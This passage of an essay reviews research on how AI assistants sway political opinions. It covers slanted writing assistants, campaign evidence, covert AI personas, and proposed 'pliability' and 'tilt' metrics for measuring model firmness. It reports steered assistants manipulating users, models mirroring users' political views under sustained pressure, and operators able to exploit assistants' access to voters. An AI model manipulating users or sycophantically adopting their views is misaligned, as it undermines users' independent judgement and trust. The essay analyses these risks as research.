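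The researchers deliberately slanted the writing assistants, so these results are closer to those from the steered chats and don't conflict with the null result for unsteered chats. Both experiments suggest that a deliberate slant influences people. Judging by the writing experiment, a notice saying "this AI may be biased" probably wouldn't protect them, perhaps partly because people wrote the argument themselves, with some of the assistant's words in it, and then treated it as their own.

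Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" because few people realise it is happening. But someone who has read a warning isn't deceived about the bias, so the case fits poorly with a definition based on deception. It fits better with one based on people being unable to explain why their opinions changed.

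We don't yet know how using ordinary assistants for months affects people's political opinions. In other tasks, people give weight to an AI's disagreement. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Political opinions are probably harder to change than a quick judgment about faces.

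### From the laboratory to campaigns

Sceptics argue that large effects in experiments have not led to large effects on elections. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which conversations with models moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100. But researchers pay people to take part in such experiments, whereas a campaign first has to get voters' attention. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but would not transform it.

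Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* concludes that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted on the 2024 elections. It explains that mass persuasion is difficult, that the right audience is hard to reach, and that targeting voters with personalised messages has had limited success. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* draws a parallel with Cambridge Analytica, the firm that supposedly swayed votes in 2016 with such messages, although critics saw little more than marketing hype.

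One reply is that campaigns have barely tried the methods that work in experiments. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, campaigns rely heavily on emotional appeals, while chatbots were most persuasive in calm, evidence-based conversations. Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* that no candidate had yet realised AI's potential to change campaigning.

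Findings were similar after California's primary in June 2026. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of campaigners and strategists said they used AI daily, but describes the use as largely operational, such as researching opponents and analysing conversations with voters. If few campaigns have voters talk to a persuasive model, the lack of an effect on elections is weak evidence of what such a model could do.

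Another reply, about covert influence, comes from King's College London's *Weaponising AI*, which argues that cheap, automated personas can now run continuously and adapt their messages, which once took the resources of a state. This is a claim about what is possible, not a measured effect on voters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says there is little evidence so far of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale, though this may change. Private chats leave few public traces, so having little evidence of abuse is less reassuring than it would be for posters or television advertisements.

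Getting attention is much less of a problem for an assistant that people already consult. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain the ballot is already giving it the attention that a campaign would have to buy. The organisations that run the assistants are best placed to exploit this, and they don't need to use arguments to change the model's opinions.

### The case for a movable model

Making models ignore political arguments would block some of these routes, but the models would then keep whatever positions their training gave them, even when a user pointed out a one-sided assumption. On the survey issues that Aldahoul and colleagues examined, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

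A model that resisted all persuasion would keep its factual errors. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models only to resist persuasion, the models rejected most corrections as well. Political questions depend on facts that change after training, such as the contents of a new law, and a user may be right about them when the model is wrong.

However, a model that agrees with everyone only exchanges its own bias for the user's. Being open to argument is useful to the extent that good reasons change the model's answers more than bad ones do, and that repeating "I disagree" doesn't change them at all. A model can also respond to an argument without taking a side. For example, if a user argues convincingly that a higher minimum wage would eliminate more jobs in a poor region than the model's summary indicated, the model can correct the summary and still leave the user to decide whether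 the higher pay is worth the job losses.

A change in a model's political opinion within one conversation affects only that user, but a change that enters shared memory or training data could affect many people who never saw the argument behind it. Developers could therefore let a model change its answer within a chat and carefully check what carries over, rather than making the model equally hard to persuade everywhere.

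### What an even-handedness score can miss

The stated aims of OpenAI and Anthropic are more about neutrality than resistance to persuasion. A model that gives way to anyone who argues with it could still do well on a test of even-handedness, because it would yield equally to both sides.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own model on Anthropic's even-handedness test, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mirrored the user on most topics in the Brazilian debates run by Nogueira and colleagues. The two results are compatible, though they come from different models and different tasks. Single-question tests also don't capture gradual changes, such as the models' shift towards the views of simulated users who kept asking for an opinion.

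A test with sustained pressure could measure balance and firmness separately. Suppose that a model's baseline on a 0–100 scale is *b*, and that two equally persistent users argue with it in separate conversations, one from the left and one from the right. If the model ends at *l* and *r*, then

pliability = r − l

tilt = (l + r)/2 − b

In an invented example, a model with a baseline of 50 ends at 20 with the left-wing user and 80 with the right-wing one. Its tilt is 0 because it moves equally far in both directions, but its pliability is 60. Another model with the same baseline ends at 35 and 55. Its pliability is 20 and its tilt is −5, so it moves less overall, but more easily to the left than to the right.

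Neither number shows whether the reasons mattered, so the test would also need a control in which users only repeat that they disagree.
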